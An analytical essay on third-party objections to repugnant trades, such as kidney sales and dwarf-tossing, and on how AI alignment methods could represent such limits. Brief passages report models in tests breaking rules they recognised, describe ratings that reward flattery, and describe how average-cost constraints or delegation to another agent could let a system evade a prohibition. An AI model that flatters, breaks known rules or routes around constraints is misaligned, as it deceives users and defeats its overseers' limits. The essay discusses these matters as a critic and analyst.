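The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference personal if it is about what the person holding it does or gets, and external if it is about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued in 1977 that equal consideration for everyone requires us to respect personal preferences and ignore external ones, because otherwise we would count some people twice.

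Suppose Anna and Ben have equally good claims to the only available kidney. If we count only what each wants for themselves, they tie. If we also count ten neighbours who like Anna better, she wins eleven to one because she is more popular, although Ben needs the kidney just as much.

A third-party objection is an external preference by definition, so Dworkin's filter would remove all the objections in the horse-meat vote. It would also remove the votes of Californians who never eat horse but wanted their neighbours to be free to eat it. Only the preferences of people who wanted to buy or sell the meat would count, and the market would stay open.

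The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. He would have left out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. On this view, an objection to surrogacy would not count if it came from spite towards gay couples, but it would if it came from worry about the surrogates. A system would need to know people's motives to apply this rule.

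The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". A society can filter preferences before adding them up, or it can add up all of them and then let rights block unacceptable results. Take the earlier example of a sale worth 100 points to the parties, which a thousand outsiders together count as a loss of 500. If we filter out the outsiders' objections, the total is +100 and the sale goes ahead. If we count their objections but give the parties a right to trade, the sale still goes ahead, but the total of −400 shows that people objected.

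Without some such limit, adding up preferences can have terrible results. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If expulsion counts as minus 1,000 points for each member of the minority and plus one for each member of the majority, the sum favours expulsion once the majority is more than 1,000 times as large. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, replied that real bigots don't have such intense desires. Chang answers that even mild desires can outweigh the harm to the minority if enough people have them.

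### Sen's paradox

In 1959 the US Post Office banned *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an adulterous affair, from the mail. Roth mentions the ban as a case of repugnance with little effect on outsiders. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen used the same book to show that letting people make their own private choices can conflict with giving them what they all prefer.

His example has one copy of the book and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. They rank the three outcomes as follows.

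| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would dislike reading the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather Prude had to.

Now apply two principles. One is that each man should decide whether he himself reads the book, if the alternative is that nobody does. Prude prefers nobody to himself, so society should too. Lewd prefers himself to nobody, so society should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". The other principle, which economists name after Vilfredo Pareto, is that society should follow a preference everyone shares. Both men rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". Together these give

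$$\text{nobody} \succ \text{Prude} \succ \text{Lewd} \succ \text{nobody}$$

where ≻ means "is better than". The ranking goes round in a circle, so society has no best choice. If nobody reads the book, we have overruled Lewd about his own reading. If Prude reads it, we have overruled Prude about his. If Lewd reads it, both men would have preferred something else.

Sen proved that the problem is general. If people may have any preferences at all, no method can always follow unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide one private matter. He concluded that we should not always follow unanimous preferences.

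The paradox gives Dworkin some support, since the two men agree only because each cares what the other reads. If we count only what each wants to read himself, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the circle disappears. Another way out is to say that a choice stops being private when other people mind it. Sen (1971) objected in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a reply to critics, that liberty would then cover only acts that nobody opposes.

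Chang prefers to let people give up their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be happier than if Lewd read it. This satisfies both principles, though somebody would have to check that Lewd kept his promise. Such agreements are less helpful for repugnant transactions, because the dispute is often about whether a person may trade away a right, such as the right to keep both kidneys.

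In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He concludes that a democratic training process cannot protect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that no single model can be aligned with everyone. He therefore recommends models for particular groups of users. Because different voting rules can produce different models from the same ratings, he also wants developers to disclose the rule they use.

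His example does not show the conflict, however. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is complicated. One rater's order is "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other's is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra's liberal judgements put "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". This ranking is consistent and respects the only preference the raters share, "complicated" over "fascist".

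Sen's theorem still holds, but it implies less than Mishra suggests. It shows that no method works for some combinations of preferences, but a given group of raters may not have such preferences. A single model can also give different users different answers, for example by summarising the novel for Lewd and leaving Prude alone. The conflict returns if the developers also train the model on what each man wants for the other, so they need to decide whether external preferences count before they combine the ratings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the standard training method does not directly address how to combine conflicting preferences, and cites several papers that found problems with it, such as minority groups getting too little weight.

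### Objections that faded and objections that grew

Third-party objections also have a poor historical record. As the old objection to charging interest softened, so did attitudes to debt. Roth notes that in colonial America, people who couldn't pay their debts could be sent to prison or into indentured servitude. Legislators made bankruptcy law less punitive as debt became more respectable and support for servitude declined.

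Opposition to same-sex marriage has faded much faster in many countries. But Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which majorities reject homosexuality in countries across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa and in parts of Eurasia. These countries have well over two billion adults between them. Sex between people of the same sex is still a crime in 67 countries.

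The legal scholar Aristides Hatzis uses same-sex marriage to argue that governments should not give weight to moral offence when they decide who has which rights. In *Economic accounts for repugnance*, a survey of how economists treat such objections, Cserne thinks the argument works for laws that grant or deny rights to a particular group, but that it does not rule out giving moral offence some weight in other policies.

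The historical argument has a weakness, because people can stop objecting to something without having been wrong to object. They may just have got used to it, as customers might get used to paying more for shovels after every storm. People have also come to object to trades they once accepted. Americans once bought and sold slaves openly, and the few who objected often had no part in the trade.

Slavery isn't a repugnant transaction in the strict sense, because the enslaved people were not willing parties and suffered terribly. Dworkin's filter would include their preferences and reject the trade, while a method that learned only from sales would include only the preferences of the traders and planters.

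Indentured servitude is a harder case for Dworkin, since many emigrants agreed to it. Courts have read the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, as forbidding these contracts too. If we ignored what outsiders think, a poor emigrant and a willing master could sign such a contract. A defender of Dworkin could reply that the ban protects the servant's own interest in being able to leave later. That is a good argument, but it relies on a view about which of the servant's interests matter most, since he preferred the contract when he signed it.

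### Whether a price can spoil something

Dworkin would exclude objections to other people's trades because they are external preferences, while some economists would count them as costs. Cserne reports that Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein suggest government agencies should measure people's moral commitments by what they would pay, for example to protect dolphins, but would leave out racist preferences because the law forbids counting them.

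The legal scholar Eyal Zamir, whom Cserne quotes, holds that a moral objection is a judgement, not a preference. Nobody can correct me if I say I prefer tea, but if I say that no one should sell a kidney, I can be wrong, and whether I am depends on my reasons, not on how many people agree or how strongly they feel. On this view, we should consider the reasons for an objection instead of dismissing it just because it concerns other people or adding it to a total.

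Three philosophers have given influential arguments for objecting to some trades. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1993 that different goods should be valued in different ways. We use a hammer, respect a person and love a child, so treating a child as merchandise expresses the wrong attitude towards her. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel argued that a price can corrupt a good by changing how people regard it, even when the sale is fair. Debra Satz was more concerned with the people involved. She called markets noxious when the participants are very vulnerable, when they have weak agency because they lack information or others decide for them, or when the results are seriously harmful to them or to society.

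Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, the defender of paid plasma, disagree with all three. They hold that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They accept that some things are wrong to own at all. They think any other objection to a market concerns either a feature that regulation could remove or what the payment symbolises, which is a matter of local convention.

Anderson's argument is vulnerable to this last point. Cserne describes a well-off professional who offers money to a homeless man selling magazines but won't take the magazine, because she wants to give to charity. The seller may prefer a sale, which is less degrading than begging. In that case, payment expresses more respect than a gift does. Brennan and Jaworski allow that we should follow such conventions as we follow good manners. But if paying for a kidney were only bad manners, that would be a poor reason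 to let thousands of patients die. Anderson also thinks conventions can change, because people can revise their shared understandings by argument, provided they take part as equals.

Sandel's argument seems strongest for public offices. A judge doesn't charge the parties for a verdict, and it would be outrageous for her to sell it. Brennan and Jaworski could answer that the verdict was never hers to give away, because she owes it to whoever has the better case. Their principle then holds, but only given prior rules about who may give what to whom. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a system of private property depends on some things staying outside it. Nobody's property would be safe if people could buy votes and officials.

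Sandel's claim is harder to defend for kidneys and plasma. Studies of blood donation have largely failed to support the prediction that payment drives out giving. The remaining claim is that a bought kidney is morally worse than a given one even if everybody benefits, and this is again the dispute about meaning.

Satz's argument is harder for Brennan and Jaworski to answer because it does not depend on what a sale symbolizes. If a hospital where 100 people a year give a kidney, mostly to relatives, starts paying $30,000 per kidney, another 100 people may come forward, mostly because they are in debt. Each sale might be acceptable on its own, but poor people would then bear a much larger share of the surgical risk. This shift is not visible under a principle that compares one gift with one sale.

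As Brennan and Jaworski suggest, regulation could help, for example by requiring a waiting period and independent advice. Requiring sellers to have a minimum income would prevent the most desperate sales, but it would also exclude the people who most want the money. In a review that Cserne quotes, J. Alvin Stout and Amy Carothers argue more generally that even if each fault has a rule that can fix it, one set of rules may not be able to fix them all.

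Michael Trebilcock, a legal scholar, argues that banning a bad option rarely gives poor people a better one. He allows for exceptions, such as Britain's laws against child labour, which came before the growth of public schooling. Satz's concerns therefore justify looking closely at how a market affects its sellers, but not always banning it.

### Dwarf-tossing in France

A ban is harder to justify when the person objectors want to protect disagrees with them, as when the French performer Manuel Wackenheim sued to keep his job. The bans he challenged followed a 1991 statement by France's interior ministry, which cited, among other things, the European Convention on Human Rights' article forbidding degrading treatment.

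He won in the lower courts, but the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, restored the bans because the sport "affronted human dignity". He complained to the United Nations committee that France had discriminated against him and violated his right to employment, and said there was no work for dwarfs in the country. The committee found that the ban was not abusive and was necessary to protect public order, which in its view involved human dignity.

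People who oppose dwarf-tossing do so whether or not the dwarf is paid, so the case isn't really about commodification, and Brennan and Jaworski's principle does not settle it. According to its summary, a 2003 Ontario bill simply makes it an offence to engage in the sport. If the bill's sponsors had been worried only about injuries, they could have proposed helmets and knee pads.

The case for the ban depends on whose dignity is at stake. If it is Wackenheim's own, the authorities overruled a competent adult about what degrades him. His lack of other work suggests the kind of vulnerability that concerns Satz, but the authorities took away his job without finding him another. If the sport harms other people of short stature, perhaps by encouraging drinkers to throw them too or employers to laugh at them, that is an ordinary harm that researchers could look for evidence of. It would be a much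 better reason for a ban, and one that Wackenheim's consent would not remove.

The remaining possibility is that the sport damages a dignity everyone shares, which is how Roth reads the rulings. But one could say the same about nearly any conduct that a majority finds degrading. Opponents of same-sex marriage also appealed to a shared good, the meaning of marriage. Still, Wackenheim could present his case and read the reasons for the decision. If the towns had instead trained a reward model on residents' ratings, he would have received a low score without a hearing or an explanation.

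### Telling an objection from a distaste

Cserne thinks economists should help distinguish gut reactions that reflect a good reason from moral panic and self-serving misinformation. One way to start is to ask objectors for their reasons. Someone who says only that surrogacy disgusts her has told us only how she feels. If she adds that surrogates can't easily withdraw once they are pregnant, other people can check the claim and suggest a remedy. But articulate people can find reasons for almost anything, and someone who can't explain her objection may still have noticed a real wrong, so it makes sense to ask her further questions before discounting her view.

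An objection should also count for more if people would still hold it with correct information. Little evidence supports the fear that paid donors' plasma spreads disease, so that fear should carry little weight, however many people share it. People can still object on grounds of dignity when they know the facts, and most of the opposition to steep price rises for hand sanitiser also remained when people had correct information.

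Objectors who are willing to give something up for their objection are more likely to be sincere. A taxpayer might accept a higher bill so that plasma comes from unpaid donors, or a patient might refuse to buy a place in the queue. This is a reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't make them right, because fanatics will also sacrifice a great deal. Measuring the sacrifice in dollars, as Posner and Sunstein suggest, also favours the rich. A woman who would pay $1,000 to stop a trade doesn't have an objection ten times as good as that of a woman who can afford only $100. And the person who loses the most is often not the objector but somebody else, such as the patient who goes without a kidney.

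An opponent of same-sex marriage could do well by all these standards. He might have religious reasons, believe nothing false about gay couples and give generously to a campaign against it. The main problem with his objection is that it would deny a minority a status he keeps for himself. The majority in Williams's example likewise wants to expel people it does not regard as equals. A ban on selling kidneys applies to its supporters too, although it places a heavier burden on patients and people who need money.

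The test of respect for the people restricted therefore does more than the others to separate objections that deserve weight from those that don't. People also disagree most about this test. The French judges who put Wackenheim out of work believed they were defending human dignity.

Even a good objection need not lead to a ban. Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar, distinguishes goods that many people do not want priced at all from goods that they do not want the rich to buy first. In the second case, a public agency could meet the objection and keep the trade by paying suppliers and allocating the goods by need. Many respondents in the kidney survey would have accepted such a system.

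### Aligning AI to aspirations

Kazeev and Phan would avoid some of these difficulties by aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", in the words of their paper's title, rather than to aggregated preferences. For example, people say they want an honest assistant, but they often reward flattery when they rate answers. Training on those ratings gives them an assistant they would not choose on reflection.

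Their alternative is a minimum standard that no local preference can override. A system should be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are side constraints on how it does so. A medical assistant may not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even if the exaggeration would persuade a patient to keep taking it. Once the system meets this minimum, it should adapt to local values wherever no outside standard makes one side correct, as with individualism and collectivism.

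They answer six objections:

- **Users may abandon an honest assistant for a flattering one.** Kazeev and Phan reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, and that its costs may change what the market rewards.
- **Adding up preferences is more democratic.** Majorities have often supported discrimination, they answer, and in practice the preferences come from whichever raters a developer paid.
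- **The floor is Western.** They concede that it belongs to a tradition, but argue that developers can test each part against something other than opinion, as they can test accuracy against the facts.
- **AI should follow what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.** This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. Kazeev and Phan reply that developers can check the floor today, and that it would forbid kind lies even if an idealised humanity approved of them.
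- **Regulators require "human-centred values".** They read the rules as demanding safety, rights and accountability, not a copy of what people currently prefer.
- **The argument relies too heavily on one theory of why societies fail.** They say it requires only that bad values and bad conditions reinforce each other, whatever came first.

The proposal deals well with objections that rest on factual mistakes. A system that met the floor would not repeat that medicines from paid plasma are dangerous, however many raters believed it. The proposal offers much less guidance on objections about dignity. Kazeev and Phan do not discuss what should be for sale, but since no outside standard settles whether a kidney should be, their criterion implies that the system should present the range of reasonable views. If a user asked for help selling a kidney, the lawfulness requirement would rule it out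 in Chicago but might allow it in Tehran. The system would then depend on national laws, which Roth and Wang found to be a poor guide to public opinion.

The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. They propose it to keep AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. Yet none of its requirements mentions equality, and they say that no outside standard settles gender roles. Where the law allows a man to hit his wife, a system could give him accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to control her. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safeguards against lawful but harmful requests, but they do not derive these from the floor. To rule out such advice on principle, developers would have to add something like equal respect for persons, and people who accept equal respect still disagree about whether it forbids selling a kidney.

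## How an AI system could represent limits on what is for sale

People who agree that an objection to selling kidneys deserves weight can still disagree about how an AI system should account for it. A developer could treat the objection as a disadvantage to weigh against benefits, as a prohibition, or as a reason to leave some options unranked, and the resulting systems may recommend opposite policies.

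A hypothetical country is choosing among three kidney policies: donors keep giving kidneys without pay, a public agency pays donors and allocates the kidneys by need, or patients buy kidneys directly. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | No payment | Agency pays | Direct sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lives saved a year, small gain | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Extra lives saved a year, large gain | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
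| Who gets the kidneys | Those in most need | Those in most need | Those who can pay |
| Public spending | Unchanged | Higher | Lower |

Most people in this country are uneasy about paying donors at all, and they object much more strongly to patients buying kidneys.

### Penalties and taboo terms

The simplest method subtracts points from any option that people object to:

$$U = L - k$$

*L* is the number of extra lives saved, and *k* is the penalty, measured in lives. Suppose *k* is 200 if an agency pays and 1,000 for direct sale. At the small gain, not paying scores highest, with 0 against −100 for agency payment and −850 for direct sale. At the large gain, direct sale scores highest, with 2,000 against 1,800 for agency payment and 0 for not paying.

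A penalty can represent the views of people who would drop their objection for a large enough benefit, like the 18 percent of Americans in the kidney survey who switched to supporting payment. But a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty, so this approach does not suit someone with a protected value.

Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, penalise a combination of changes instead of a single feature. They start from a discrete-choice model, a formula that predicts which option a person will pick, and add a term for taboo trade-offs:

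$$V = \sum_m \beta_m x_m + \tau I$$

Each *x* is a change from the current situation, such as a higher tax, and each β is the weight people give it. *I* equals 1 if the option makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, and 0 otherwise. The taboo term τ is negative and applies to a policy that lowers taxes and lets more people die on the roads, but not to one that raises taxes to save lives.

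If lives are the only sacred value in the formula, neither kind of payment for kidneys is taboo, because both save lives. The developer has to add another sacred value, such as allocation by need. Suppose losing allocation by need subtracts 250 points, the change in public spending adds or subtracts 50, and τ is −800. Direct sale then loses 1,000 points overall, as before, but agency payment loses only 50. At the small gain, agency payment now scores highest, with 50 points. At the large gain, direct sale again scores highest, with 2,000 points to agency payment's 1,950.

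The formula can also raise a policy's score when the policy gets worse. If the government wasted everything it saved through direct sale, nothing ordinary would have improved, so the taboo term would no longer apply and the score would rise by 750 points. People do sometimes react a little like this, as when they accepted the doll auction once the shop gave the proceeds to UNICEF, but destroying the proceeds would presumably not have made the auction acceptable to them.

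### Constraints and priorities

A side constraint removes the forbidden options first and then picks the best of the rest:

$$\max_x L(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) = 0$$

If *C* counts the kidneys that patients buy, the constraint rules out direct sale, and agency payment ranks first at both gains. If *C* counts every kidney that anyone pays for, only the unpaid system remains.

Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a system that learns by trial and error. Training looks for the way of acting, π, that earns the most reward *R* on average while keeping the average cost *C* at or below a limit *d*:

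$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

A common solution is to penalize the system by an amount λ for each unit of cost, and to raise λ for as long as the system exceeds the limit. In the example, direct sale saves 50 more lives than agency payment at the small gain and 1,000 more at the large one. If direct sale counts as one unit of cost, λ must rise above 50 in the first case and above 1,000 in the second. A fixed penalty would have stayed the same as the gain from direct sale grew.

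The limit applies to an average, however. With *d* set at one sale per thousand cases, a system that handled 100,000 cases could arrange 100 sales and still comply. Setting *d* to zero helps only if the developer can recognise a sale, and a payment can look like generous travel expenses. If a prohibition has no exceptions, it is safer to also deny the system the means to violate it, for example by giving it no access to payments in transplant cases.

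The developer must also decide whose sales to count. If *C* includes every sale in the country, the system might broker one sale to prevent two others. Someone who thinks brokering a kidney is wrong would want *C* to count only what the system itself does. A constraint also applies regardless of the harm that results. If agency payment were impossible, the constraint would still rule out direct sale, even though direct sale would save 3,000 lives. People with a protected value accept that consequence, but patients who need a kidney may not.

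A lexical ordering ranks the objectives themselves and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. For objectives *f₁* and *f₂*,

$$x \succ y \iff f_1(x) > f_1(y), \ \text{or} \ f_1(x) = f_1(y) \ \text{and} \ f_2(x) > f_2(y)$$

Freedman and colleagues' kidney-matching software works this way, putting the number of transplants first and the public's scores second. Suppose the first objective is to stay close to unpaid donation, with agency payment one step away and direct sale two steps away, and the second is to save lives. Unpaid donation then ranks first at both gains, but if the objectives are reversed, direct sale does.

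When every option breaks the rule, a lexical ordering, unlike a side constraint, still selects the one that breaks it least. Its weakness is that finely measured objectives almost never tie, so the lower-ranked ones almost never affect the choice. If the first objective were to minimise the chance that any patient buys a kidney, reducing that chance from two in a million to one in a million would take priority over saving 2,000 lives.

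### Leaving options unranked

The methods described so far rank every option they allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives for incomplete preferences, such as giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. They also mention CP-nets, which are diagrams of conditional preferences, such as a preference for noncash rewards over cash if an agency pays.

Suppose the country's people give only a range for each penalty, 50 to 500 lives for agency payment and 700 to 10,000 lives for direct sale. One policy then ranks above another only if it scores higher for every pair of penalties in those ranges.

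At the small gain, agency payment scores between −400 and 50, and direct sale scores between −9,850 and −550. Agency payment and the no-payment option therefore both beat direct sale, but neither beats the other. At the large gain, agency payment scores between 1,500 and 1,950, so it beats the no-payment option. Direct sale scores between −7,000 and 2,300, so it can't be ranked against either.

This accurately records what people were willing to say, but somebody still has to choose a policy. Gaps in the ranking can also be exploited. At the small gain, the system might agree to switch from an agency scheme that saves 120 lives to no payment, and then to an agency scheme that saves only 100. It would not rank either switch as a loss, but together they would result in 20 fewer lives saved. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option the system has already given up would prevent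 this.

The table lists the policies from best to worst under each method.

| Method | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No payment, agency, direct sale | Direct sale, agency, no payment |
| Taboo term | Agency, no payment, direct sale | Direct sale, agency, no payment |
| Side constraint against direct sale | Agency, no payment | Agency, no payment |
| Lexical ordering, unpaid donation first | No payment, agency, direct sale | No payment, agency, direct sale |
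| Partial order | Agency and no payment unranked, both above direct sale | Agency above no payment, direct sale unranked |

A real population includes firm supporters, firm opponents and people who switch, so no row will fit everyone. A developer could use a different method for each group, but would then need a rule for combining the groups' answers.

### Do people's choices contain a taboo term?

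Chorus and colleagues tested their formula on 99 Dutch car commuters, who each voted for or against 16 versions of a national road scheme. Every version raised or lowered each of four things: car tax by €300 a year, the daily commute by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. When a scheme cut tax or travel time but increased deaths or injuries, the commuters disliked it more than their views of the separate changes would explain. This extra dislike was almost as strong as their dislike of a commute 20 minutes longer.

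The evidence is fairly weak. The effect just missed the usual 5 percent level in a two-sided test, and the data could not distinguish one kind of taboo trade-off from another. When the researchers let the effect vary between people, it varied a lot. One fitted model implies that about a third of commuters liked a scheme better because it was taboo, but that result probably reflects the bell curve the model assumes more than commuters' actual preferences.

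A larger study found a clearer effect in one setting but not in another. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) asked 708 Dutch adults to choose between health insurance policies with different premiums and numbers of deaths. They first estimated that people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. When they added a term to their model for aversion to taboo trade-offs, the estimate fell to €0.57, and people would pay about €20 a month to avoid a policy that saved money but led to more deaths. Much of the first estimate therefore reflected an objection to trading lives for money rather than the value people placed on saving lives.

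In the second experiment, 691 people considered raising premiums to make more donated organs fit for transplant, and the average taboo term was not significant. In the insurance study, Smeele and colleagues also sorted people into three groups, whose willingness to pay to avoid trading lives for money ranged from about €7 to €38 a month. They fixed the taboo term at zero in any group where it was significantly positive, so their final model could not contain a group that favoured such trades.

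Chorus and colleagues warn against moving too quickly from their formula to policy. A citizen may feel uncomfortable if she has to trade lives for lower taxes herself, but not if the government decides without asking her. If the taboo term measures only the discomfort of choosing, letting an AI system choose would remove that discomfort but not any objection to the policy itself.

### Standards for a role

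Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with negotiated standards. Under those standards, a system that allocates kidneys would follow different rules from a general assistant, just as a transplant coordinator may not sell places on the waiting list but a journalist may write about people who do.

To build such a system, a hospital could bring together patients, donors, surgeons and insurers and ask each which rules they could accept, given that the others must accept them too. Developers would then ask raters whether an answer follows the agreed rules, rather than which answer they prefer. A rater who favours kidney sales could still recognise that a coordinator who arranged one had broken the rules.

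The proposal is a research agenda, so there is little evidence yet that standards negotiated this way would produce better systems. It also moves the dispute about third-party objections to an earlier stage, because someone has to decide whether outsiders who object to kidney sales can take part in the negotiation. If they are excluded, the parties might agree to a market that most of the country opposes, but including them could let a determined minority prevent any agreement.

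### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments that use them. They want to align these institutions together with AI systems, because a system that does exactly what its operator intends can still harm society if the operator's goals are bad. They think this requires "thick" models of value, which, unlike a ranking or a loose list of principles, specify what counts as a value and how values support one another.

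They list kidney exchange among their examples of institutions built on preferences. That is only partly fair, because kidney exchange has its present form because of a rule against payment, and nobody derived that rule from the patients' rankings.

Their best-developed example is a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would attend to when choosing a response. People who at first wanted to tell her what the Bible says came to mention considerations such as whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Their judgements form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to pick the values that a developer could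 use to choose responses.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that a model trained on the resulting values would behave well. The method might also work poorly for repugnance. It filters out slogans in favor of things a person attends to, and "no one should sell a kidney" can look like a slogan even when it is a considered rule. An interviewer might turn it into concern about desperate donors, which a well-designed market could address while still breaking the original rule.

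Edelman and colleagues also describe inferring norms from collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. If many shops still charge $15 for shovels after a storm, although they could sell them all for $20, a system might infer that a norm keeps the price down. It would have to rule out other explanations, such as price-gouging laws or fear of losing customers.

For markets, they propose AI intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved customers' lives. A gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy, not when they renewed a membership they never used. This could reward better products, but it wouldn't limit what sellers may sell. Because the intermediary represents its customers, it has no obvious reason to consider outsiders who object to the trade. A critic like Sandel might also dislike a contract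 that puts a price on friendship by measuring how connected a customer feels.

Edelman and colleagues' proposal for negotiation leaves more room for limits. AI agents would commit to values as well as terms, and would check that an agreement is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that would enforce it. An agent bargaining over a kidney in Chicago would find that no court will uphold the contract. People who object to a sale but can't enforce anything would still have no direct say. Edelman and colleagues describe their whole approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

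### Following the law

A developer could instead let legislatures and courts set the limits. The system would work out which country's laws apply to a trade, look them up, and refuse to take part if they forbid it. Laws are public, can be challenged, and come with precedents and procedures for interpretation, which Edelman and colleagues think a bare list of principles lacks.

Evidence on whether systems can do this reliably is discouraging, though much of it concerns older models. In the tests on cultural taboos and in the simulated vending businesses, models broke rules they could recognise.

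The law can also poorly reflect what people object to, as with Germany's ban on surrogacy. It can lag behind practice too, since legislators began to restrict surveillance pricing only after companies had the tools for it. Sometimes officials decide under a broad legal standard, as with the American public-interest test for event contracts. Obeying the law is therefore a reasonable minimum for a system that acts in the world, but it doesn't settle what to do about lawful trades that many people find wrong.

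### Better questions

All these alternatives require new institutions or untested methods, so it may be better to improve surveys of preferences. Researchers could ask about policies rather than personal purchases, and offer answers such as "never, whatever the benefit" and "I can't compare these". They could repeat each question with larger or smaller benefits and link each person's answers. The kidney survey did much of this, and statistical methods like the one Smeele and colleagues used can find groups with different views. Preferences about policies can include constraints, since someone may prefer a system that never arranges kidney sales to one that weighs each case.

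Edelman and colleagues reply that the possible comparisons are endless, so a researcher needs a theory of what people value before she can choose which to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, she has to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness would test it. They are right, but interviews can suggest good questions, and Kahneman and colleagues found a revealing one by including the shovel's old price.

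Asking people better questions does less to settle whose objections should count or how to combine them, and Sen's paradox can arise even when everyone's preferences are known. The alternatives have this difficulty too. Negotiators have to decide who takes part, and the main evidence for moral graphs is itself a survey of whether people thought the process was fair. Improved preference methods could therefore be the main way to find out what people object to, while someone accountable to those people decides which objections the system must respect.

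### What developers have published

AI companies now make many of these decisions in documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI announced a new version of one such document on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

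Several provisions of OpenAI's Model Spec bear on contested trades. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and OpenAI has added a default on following relevant social norms. In principle, this allows an AI system to consider third-party objections, but the phrase does not specify which norms are relevant when a country is divided. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals. That would cover a donor who suffers after an operation more clearly than a stranger who thinks the sale was wrong.

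The Model Spec arranges instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's root-level rules at the top. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version puts more emphasis on using these rules to prevent violations of applicable laws. The new version also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Under this wording, an agent that may not arrange a kidney sale could not hire another agent to arrange it. However, the guidance on controlling side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it.

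According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, emphasizes character and virtue more, while OpenAI's consists more of principles and rules of action. Edelman and colleagues worry generally about guiding models by written principles. They point out that a model told only to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and that developers can't reliably predict which. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its document.

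### Informing, advising and acting

The right rule also depends on what a person asks the system to do. Suppose a woman in Chicago who owes $30,000 asks whether people can sell a kidney. The system should mainly be accurate, and it can explain that American law forbids the sale, that Iran allows it under a regulated programme, and that the surgery carries risks. People who object to kidney sales rarely object to others knowing about them, and the public can't debate the ban without such facts. A list of brokers who arrange illegal operations is different, because it would give her much of what she needs to carry out the sale.

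If she asks whether she *should* sell a kidney abroad, the system is advising her, so her own interests and values matter most. It can mention other people's objections as considerations and suggest ways to deal with the debt. A partial order may be useful because it lets the system tell her which options are clearly worse without ranking the rest. The new Model Spec has a similar approach to advice in general. By Mowshowitz's account of it, a model may help a user reflect but should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

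If she asks the system to find a buyer, negotiate and collect the money, it would be taking part in the trade. Strict constraints make more sense here than for the other tasks, because a removed kidney can't be returned and copies of one agent could arrange thousands of sales before anyone noticed a mistake. The agent should check the law wherever the trade takes place and make sure that everyone involved has consented, not only the person instructing it.

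Lawful trades need limits that fit the particular objection. An agent asked to book a legal plasma donation in Texas can simply do so. An agent that sets prices for a hardware shop deals with customers who never gave it instructions. Its developer could therefore use the fairness rule from the telephone surveys to limit how far it may raise prices in an emergency. The developer should be able to tell the shop's owner who chose that rule if she asks.
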